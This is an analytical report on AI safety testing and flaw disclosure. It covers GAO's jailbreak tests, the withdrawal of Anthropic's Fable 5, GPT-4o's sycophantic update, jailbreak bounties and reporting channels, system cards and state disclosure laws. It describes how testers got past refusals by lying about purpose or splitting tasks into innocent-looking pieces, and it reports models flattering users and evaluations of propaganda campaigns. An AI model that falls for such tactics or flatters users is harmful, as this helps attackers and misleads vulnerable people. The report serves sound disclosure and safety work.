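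One test per chatbot can't show how often such an attempt would work. If all four chatbots were equally easy to get past, four successes in four attempts would be reasonably consistent with any success rate above about 47%, because 0.47⁴ is about 5%. The successes were therefore probably not rare accidents, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

### Hours instead of weeks

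The weakest part of the report is GAO's claim that the chatbots, though they supplied nothing new, saved weeks or months of work. GAO timed its investigators with the chatbots but had no control group doing the same job with a search engine. The companies objected to this, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), and the objection is fair. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices with only the internet. GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators were professionals pretending to be beginners.

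But a control group would only have helped to measure uplift. These chatbots are supposed to refuse to plan terrorist attacks, and all four ended up helping. That is a failure even if a search engine would have been just as useful. The chatbots plausibly also saved a lot of time, because a beginner often doesn't know what to search for or which results to trust. GAO could settle much of the argument by giving a second team the same scenarios, the same time limit and a search engine, then asking its experts to compare the plans without knowing who wrote them.

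The companies made other objections. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings, as Mascaro reports. It also disputed the comparison between models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that GAO had used a paid American account, which it considers lower-risk and moderates differently, but this is not very reassuring because terrorists can also buy subscriptions.

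All four companies say their products have improved since the spring. This may be true, but only another test of the same kind would show whether the improvements are enough. Enforcement in the original tests came too late, when the investigators already had the plans. One company suspended the investigators' account after the test was over. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, and Brinsa notes that GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

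Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January and has promised a hearing on AI safety early in the year. According to Raw Story, she wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards and to make companies report illegal activity to the police.

### The models that Anthropic withdrew

In June 2026 the US government reacted much faster to a reported flaw. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). One of them, Claude Fable 5, had launched only days earlier. The models returned on July 1.

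The reason for the order is less certain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", meaning one that works only on a limited range of hacking requests, but they also write that Fable 5's hacking abilities reportedly prompted the government to act. These are different problems, because Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, but a model that is dangerously good at hacking will still be good at it after the fix, and someone may find another jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the jailbreak "alleged" in August, seven weeks after the order, so it shouldn't be treated as a confirmed test result.

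It is therefore unclear what, if anything, Anthropic's own tests missed. Narrow jailbreaks are easy to overlook because testers usually look for methods that work widely. FAR.AI's procedure, for example, advances a technique to the next round only if it succeeds on at least 4 of the first 8 requests. A technique that works on 10% of hacking requests would have about a 0.5% chance of doing so, assuming the requests are independent. FAR.AI's report in July that it had found no universal jailbreak against Fable 5 therefore doesn't contradict the allegation.

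In the same tests, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, while the government's decision forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over what may have been a single narrow one. The decision is easier to defend if Fable 5 was much better at hacking, since a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model can matter more than a large gap in those of a weak one. But judging the decision would require knowing what the jailbreak got Fable 5 to do. If it was a false alarm, customers needlessly lost the models for almost three weeks.

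Anthropic has since opened a public channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking with Fable 5. It has also published a scale for rating the severity of such jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The title of a Lawfare article calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system, although no law requires a licence.

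### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and within days ordinary users noticed, without jailbreaking it, that it was flattering them. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company restored the earlier version, which took 24 hours according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

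OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which don't involve real users, generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's experts had also spent time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025), and some of them thought it seemed slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that their instructions were to concentrate on tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and that the favourable A/B results persuaded OpenAI to launch.

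The update changed several things, including how the model learned from user feedback and used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward is a score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases.

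OpenAI's A/B tests were misleading as a check for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer sycophantic models, so OpenAI treated a symptom of the problem, users' preference for the model, as a reason to launch it.

The experts' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but a developer that cancelled every launch because a tester felt uncomfortable would rarely release anything. OpenAI needed a test aimed at sycophancy, which could have required no more work than the two-sided quarrels that Klem and Peters later used.

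OpenAI promised to let concerns like the experts' block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also said it would include problems such as deception and personality in its safety review, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let a group of users try a model before release. OpenAI's account is credible because the company admitted to ignoring a warning and described the same fault that users had complained about, although any company has an interest in presenting its failures as mistakes that a better process will fix.

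The update was available only briefly, and these accounts include no measurement of whether it hurt anyone. OpenAI did name mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns. It also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

### Posing as vulnerable users

Some people who ask chatbots for personal advice are children or in crisis. Testers can't ethically expose them to a chatbot to see whether it harms them, so journalists and campaigners pose as them.

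For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They classified 53% of 1,200 responses as harmful. When ChatGPT refused to answer, they could get around this by giving an innocent reason for asking.

The same year, the child-safety groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Adults using accounts registered to children talked with the characters for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. CNN and the Center used much the same method in their 2026 investigation of how chatbots respond to violent plans.

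These tests can detect failures that most tests of dangerous advice miss. FAR.AI's requests, for example, are harmful whoever makes them. A strict diet plan has legitimate uses, but a chatbot shouldn't write one for a 13-year-old who has just said she hates her body. To find that failure, a tester has to give the chatbot a reason to think it is talking to a child, then check whether it responds accordingly.

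The percentages deserve more caution. The Center, which campaigns for tighter regulation, got its 1,200 responses from only 60 prompts, so they are far from independent, and its own staff decided what counted as harmful. The Center's figure is a share of responses to prompts chosen to be risky, while the Character.AI figure is a rate per hour of conversation, so comparing them can't show which product is safer. Neither measures how often a real teenager gets a harmful reply. An adult imitating a teenager may push harder than most teenagers would, or give up sooner than a desperate one.

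Both companies later added protections. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations that November. Families had also sued both companies by then, so the tests may not have been the main reason.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), their central claim is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. The states say that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. More than a dozen private lawsuits also allege harm.

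OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The Center could test the claim about protections by sending its 60 prompts again from accounts that list the user's age as 13. If the protections work, the share of harmful responses should be well below 53%.

The tests found behaviour similar to what the lawsuits allege, but the two are different kinds of evidence, so one does not necessarily confirm the other.

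| Kind of evidence | What it says | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test finding | What a chatbot wrote to a tester | ChatGPT gave harmful responses to supposed 13-year-olds | How often real users get such responses, and what they do next |
| Allegation | What one side says happened to real people | ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions | Whether it happened as described, and whether the chatbot was the cause |
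| Measured harm | How much worse off people were because they used a chatbot | None of these tests or lawsuits provides one | Whether the same holds for other users and newer models |

A test finding could still help a state win. The state's central claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so evidence that ChatGPT was unsafe for children could support it even if nobody can show that the chatbot caused a particular death. A family suing over a death has a harder job because it needs to show what ChatGPT wrote to one person and that the person would probably have lived without it.

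AI's contribution is also hard to determine in real cases of misuse. Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan deadly mass shootings, ABC News reports. If so, they might still have planned the attacks without it. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

Measuring harm would require comparing people who use a chatbot with similar people who don't. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy came fairly close, but it measured only intentions. Researchers can't randomly assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. They could compare groups of users before and after a developer changes its safeguards, but they would need the developer's records.

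## Reporting a flaw to the developer

Many people who find flaws after release have no contract with the developer. Suppose one of them, Ines, tests chatbots in her spare time and finds a universal jailbreak. It gets one company's model to give detailed help with biological weapons, and it works on a second company's model too. She has to decide whom to tell, what to put in the report, and when to publish.

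### Coordinated disclosure

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, and the two agree on a delay before the researcher publishes, traditionally a few months, so that the maker can repair the program. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, secrecy keeps criminals from learning about the flaw while they can still exploit it, and the deadline makes it hard for the maker to ignore the report.

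A researcher can't easily report a flaw alone if it affects fifty companies. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between since 1988. It takes the report, contacts the affected companies, helps them arrange repairs, and publishes an advisory afterwards. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, no single company can then keep the flaw secret for ever.

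Anthropic accepts much of this for security flaws in its own computer systems. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it acknowledges a report within three business days, asks the researcher to agree on when to publish, and lets the researcher tell other companies about similar flaws in their services. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

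Software bugs can affect many products when those products share code. A jailbreak can work even on models that different companies built separately, so a tester who finds one may have to warn companies whose products they have never tried.

A flaw in a model may also have no clean fix. To stop a jailbreak, a developer has to retrain the model or adjust a filter, whereas a programmer can often remove an ordinary bug by changing a few lines. Other versions of the jailbreak may still work afterwards. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new filter against a technique that Amazon researchers had used on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks,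 so Ines may never publish if she waits for a complete repair.

The severity of a jailbreak depends on the answers it produces. The Amazon technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, since the original report of the jailbreak had led to Fable 5's withdrawal, but anyone with that report and access to the other models could check it.

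### Where Ines can send her report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They describe both companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own descriptions are narrower and concentrate on biology. If Ines's jailbreak had produced advice only about nerve gas, it wouldn't clearly qualify for either bounty.

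In the April 2026 round of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), entrants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the top reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses whom to admit. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also requires an application. Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with its current filters.

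| Channel | Who can use it | Top reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | A confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's public form for biological jailbreaks | Anyone | None offered | No conditions given |
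| Anthropic's channel for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the hacking channel requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. They consider the channel much better than the bounties, but suspect that Anthropic opened it because of government pressure over Fable 5, not because hacking is more dangerous than biological weapons.

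Their claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak is too strong in Anthropic's case. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form on which anyone could report one. Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email, although its disclosure policy and the rules of its security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, give different addresses. Ines could use any of these routes, but Anthropic doesn't promise to answer jailbreak reports within a set time, although it does for ordinary security flaws.

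A tester would have more trouble reporting a jailbreak to some other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

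SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants its bounty to attract reports of security flaws, such as attacks that change a victim's data, and asks people to report harmful answers through the product itself. Google (2023) had earlier excluded harmful answers that were already available online, which is reasonable because they give an attacker little help. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* also describes planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks.

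Google also argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's June repair took less than three weeks, which supports their view for a single technique. Google may still be right about the underlying weakness. But even if a bounty is the wrong format, Google's product feedback is a poor alternative for someone like Ines. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it, they could flag a particular answer but could not describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement.

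### The case against the bounties

Both authors work in this field. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for OpenAI and on behalf of the EU's AI Office. They know the reporting process first-hand, but people like them would also benefit from reporting channels that paid more and were more public.

Their strongest complaint is about confidentiality. They accept that publishing a jailbreak before the developer can respond may help criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic also have good reason to keep their test questions secret. It is harder to see why a researcher should need permission to mention a jailbreak that no longer works. A developer could reply that it might still work on another company's model, but that is also the best reason to let the researcher warn that company.

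It is unclear whether the bounty agreements allow such a warning. Before she signs anything, Ines should ask for written permission to contact other affected companies. If OpenAI or Anthropic refuses, she has to choose between the chance of a reward and the freedom to warn everyone.

The developers also grade the jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale under an internal rubric, at its sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that developers will underrate serious findings because a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They ask developers to publish enough detail for a specialist to judge whether a finding qualifies, and to allow appeals to an independent expert. They don't ask for the complete rubric, which would be unsafe to publish for biological answers because it would probably have to describe what a correct answer contains.

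They also want bounties to run all year, instead of for a month or two. For biological jailbreaks, OpenAI and Anthropic now do this.

### What to send, what to hold back and when to publish

Ines's report has to include enough detail for a stranger to reproduce the result. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know the model's name, version and mode (such as extended reasoning), the reporter's location, and whether the reporter used the website, the API or another company's product. Ines should also say how many times she tried the jailbreak, how often it worked, and which other models it affects, if any.

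She should also say whether she has published anything or plans to. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for deciding which reports to handle first. Yet only CERT/CC and Google asked for it among the 12 reporting systems the researchers compared.

Deciding how much of the model's answers to include is harder. The developer can't judge severity without seeing what the jailbreak produced, but an email containing weapons instructions is dangerous if it reaches the wrong person. Ines could send a redacted extract first and offer the rest through a secure channel. She should also stop testing once she has enough evidence, since each further successful jailbreak creates more dangerous text for her to protect.

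A tester shouldn't save or send sexual images of children, because even possessing them as evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems gave any guidance on this.

In her first message, Ines can propose a publication date, perhaps three months away. If the company doesn't reply, she can ask CERT/CC to help. When the date comes, she can publish which models were affected, what kind of harm was possible, and how each company responded. The working prompts and the harmful answers should stay private, especially if the jailbreak still works on any model.

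### Legal protection

Ines may have broken the developer's rules just by looking for harmful answers. Companies often offer security researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them for good-faith work. Anthropic's policy includes one, but only for research that follows the policy, which excludes adversarial testing of models. In the same document, Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks. A cautious lawyer could reasonably tell Ines that the company wants her report but hasn't promised not to sue her over it.

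Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't give an example of a developer suing someone for reporting a jailbreak. The risk may be small, but an unpaid volunteer couldn't easily afford to defend against a lawsuit.

In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called on developers to protect independent researchers. It announced *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors that named the lack of legal protection as one of three obstacles to fixing AI's flaws. Longpre and colleagues were still asking for that protection in 2026. A developer could provide part of it with little effort by extending its existing safe harbour to good-faith tests of its models, but that promise would bind only the developer and wouldn't protect anyone from prosecution.

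### A shared severity scale

If companies and governments graded jailbreaks in the same way, they would have less to argue about when one appeared. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic has published as an early draft, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores for four things:

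- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different hacking tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

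Graders can raise the calculated level but can't lower it, which makes it harder for a developer to play down an awkward result at the last moment. However, a developer that does its own grading still chooses the four scores.

On the last score, a technique that is already public gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential can get zero. This makes sense for deciding how quickly to respond, but a company that used the scale to set rewards would pay researchers less for keeping their findings confidential.

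The scale covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help anyone grade Ines's jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a broader scale and recommends also considering whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent.

### One report for everyone

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

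The same researchers released FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, on July 1, 2026. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool directs the user to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Other users fill in six required fields and any optional ones they choose. The tool then creates a standard report and suggests recipients. Users can send the report or download it.

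At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations. One is CERT/CC, where specialists review each report and can contact the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but none has to act on a report. The researchers had not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

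Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to check who is reporting, grade each jailbreak, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once. After a limited delay, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix the flaws. The clearing house was still a proposal in August 2026. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks, but the public can't see how much they share.

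CNAS proposes giving much of this work to the US government. The National Security Agency and the American AI centre would reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and authorise publication. This could require less trust between competitors than an industry scheme would. But the AI centre no longer publishes its own research, so it is a doubtful choice to decide what others can publish.

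Any clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which thieves would want to steal. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but an organisation that has to reproduce and grade jailbreaks needs to keep them at least until the developers have responded.

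## What developers and governments publish

A jailbreak report like Ines's goes to a few specialists, and everyone else learns how a model did in testing mainly from its system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, is one of the fullest, at about 210 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted customers can use Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and hacking. Anthropic replaced both in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

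### Dangerous advice in Anthropic's card

Anthropic ran most of its tests of harmful requests twice, once through the API with no standing instructions and once with the instructions Claude gets on Anthropic's website, claude.ai.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to single harmful requests | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.3% |
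| Safe answers to single requests about disordered eating | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Child safety conversations handled well | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled well | 60% | 94% |

The single requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the longer conversations, an older Claude model played the user, following a script written by Anthropic's policy experts.

The model gave unsafe answers to about one in 19 harmful requests through the API, but only about one in 200 on the website. A company that builds its own app on the API and quotes the website's figure would badly mislead its customers. Neither figure shows exactly what users get, because Anthropic tested the model without the filters and monitoring it adds in actual use.

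Anthropic also published results that make the new model look worse than its predecessors. Mythos 5 had given safe answers to 97.1% of harmful requests through the API. Compared with Claude Opus 5, most of the drop came from questions about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request, then gave practical details about reducing the danger. Anthropic says it grades such answers strictly and that many of them discouraged drug use. This defence is reasonable, but readers would need to see more of the answers to judge it.

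To test weapons risks, Anthropic had specialists plan catastrophic attacks using a version of the model with its safeguards removed, then rate its usefulness from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, and nobody in either field gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model might significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so it applied the safeguards meant for that risk. It judged that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

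### What the outside testers found

Three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked about 100 harmful subjects and 100 with both good and bad uses, and got useful answers on two of the second group.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that its policy allowed everything Fable had done. In one session, Fable had only found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into pieces that looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten ended with a working attack, after a weaker model had supplied the crucial steps.

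Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, but the card reports no test of this. Someone who thinks a safeguard should stop a determined person from collecting the pieces could count four failures, while Anthropic counts none. The card describes the sessions in enough detail for readers to debate this, which they couldn't do if it reported only that testers found no universal jailbreak.

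### Bias and manipulation in the card

Anthropic repeated its paired test of political even-handedness, again with a Claude model as the judge. Through the API, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and refused 2.1% of requests, compared with 94.9% and 5.1% for Mythos 5. Much of the improvement came from treating the two sides more equally when users asked for funny stories with a political point.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for bias against groups using the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public set of questions from 2021. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. In one version the text gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". In another, the text makes clear that the younger person forgot some names. The model got every question of the first kind right and 89.9% of the second. Its errors leaned very slightly away from stereotypes.

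A perfect score on half the test means that half can't show further improvement, and the questions bear little resemblance to how people use Claude. The card's bias section has no paired test on job applicants or patients, so an employer or a hospital would learn little from it about how the model would treat their applicants or patients.

To test for manipulation, Anthropic had the model try to run propaganda campaigns on simulated social media, one to discourage people from voting for a candidate and the other to inflame social divisions. The normal version of the model refused to take part. A version with most of its safety training removed scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5.

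These scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger level for manipulation, at which a model can run deceptive campaigns with less than 10% human oversight and win people's trust in order to exploit it. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, partly because Claude played the people being manipulated. That is a good reason for doubt, since simulated users can be poor substitutes for real ones. Anthropic's other reason was that the model had nearly reached the maximum score, so the test could no longer separate levels of ability near the threshold. This is not reassuring, because a model that scores that high may be well past the threshold. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic test.

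Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The company reported that a version with reduced safety training was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 at such campaigns, and that Opus 5.5 had refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison.

### What the card leaves out

Anthropic gives margins of error for its main rates on harmful requests but doesn't say how many prompts it used. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, the 60% figure has a margin of 14 percentage points either way. If that is a 95% interval and the conversations were independent, the test included only about 50 conversations. Mythos 5's rate of 54% is therefore no evidence that the new model is better.

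Anthropic also gives little explanation for some of the most worrying changes. It reports that the model did worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, but gives the rates only in a chart. Its experts describe a few examples, including that the model more readily spoke as an extremist when the user called the request an academic exercise.

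A bigger gap is the reasoning that leads from scores to decisions. Reviewing Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the newer model doesn't reach the threshold for helping to create new weapons, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it. In one exercise described in the card, no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but that doesn't show whether the limit is 4 or 8. If Anthropic decides only after seeing the score, an outsider can't tell whether it has moved the limit. cheema similarly argues that confusing wording and incomplete results in the card make it unclear how often the model recognised tests.

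### Shorter cards and outside reports

Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro was far shorter. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review written that month, Mowshowitz contrasted Google's brief overview with Anthropic's 150 pages and complained that Google often described a test without giving the result. He found several cases of this in Anthropic's card too.

Google also reported its content safety results as changes from the previous Gemini model, without the underlying rates. Such figures are of little use for judging how safe a model is, because cutting unsafe answers by a tenth could mean going from 1% to 0.9% or from 40% to 36%.

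A developer with a short card may have tested more than the card shows and published the results elsewhere. For example, Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments with Gemini 3 Pro are much better evidence about manipulation than anything in Anthropic's card. But Google published them four months after releasing the model, too late for anyone deciding whether to use it at launch.

OpenAI's cards have different priorities from Anthropic's. The GPT-6 Astra card has about 27 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and about two on jailbreaks. It also has sections on users under 18 and on mental health, and includes results from AISI and Apollo Research. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) comes with a public log of the changes OpenAI has made since publication.

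Outside testers sometimes publish their own reports, which can show how a model changed before release. OpenAI gave the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version with OpenAI's outer filters switched off. That version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, whereas GPT-6 Astra had refused them in similar tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time.

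Versions with all the safeguards on refused throughout, so a test of the complete product would have missed the weakness in the model itself. Someone who got past the outer filters could have exploited it.

### What the law requires

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made rules about what developers of the most powerful models must disclose. The three state laws deal with catastrophes, and none requires a developer to publish tests for bias against job applicants or for flattery that harms a user.

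California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Because the threshold is based on computing operations, the law could miss a dangerous model that was trained very efficiently.

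Developers can remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security before publishing, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Only the state's Office of Emergency Services sees their assessments of risks from using models internally and their reports of critical safety incidents. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year.

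New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, developers above the same revenue limit will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a company did what it wrote down, which a reader of a system card can't do.

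The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers more than the state laws do because it includes harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Manipulation here means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so a chatbot that guilt-trips a single user probably wouldn't count. Bias isn't among the four, but signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other large-scale dangers.

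The code requires developers to publish less than California's SB 53 does. Signatories send a full framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code may be affecting what Anthropic tests. Anthropic's danger levels for manipulation come from the document it uses to comply with both the code and SB 53, and SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation.

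New York and Illinois can't have enforced their laws yet. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague wording in a framework makes violations harder to establish. In February 2026, for example, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement didn't apply to this model.

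### Grading the disclosures

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure that vagueness by scoring the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasoning and the passages they relied on for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can identify exactly what it disputes.

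Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks against a limit | 17% | 39% |

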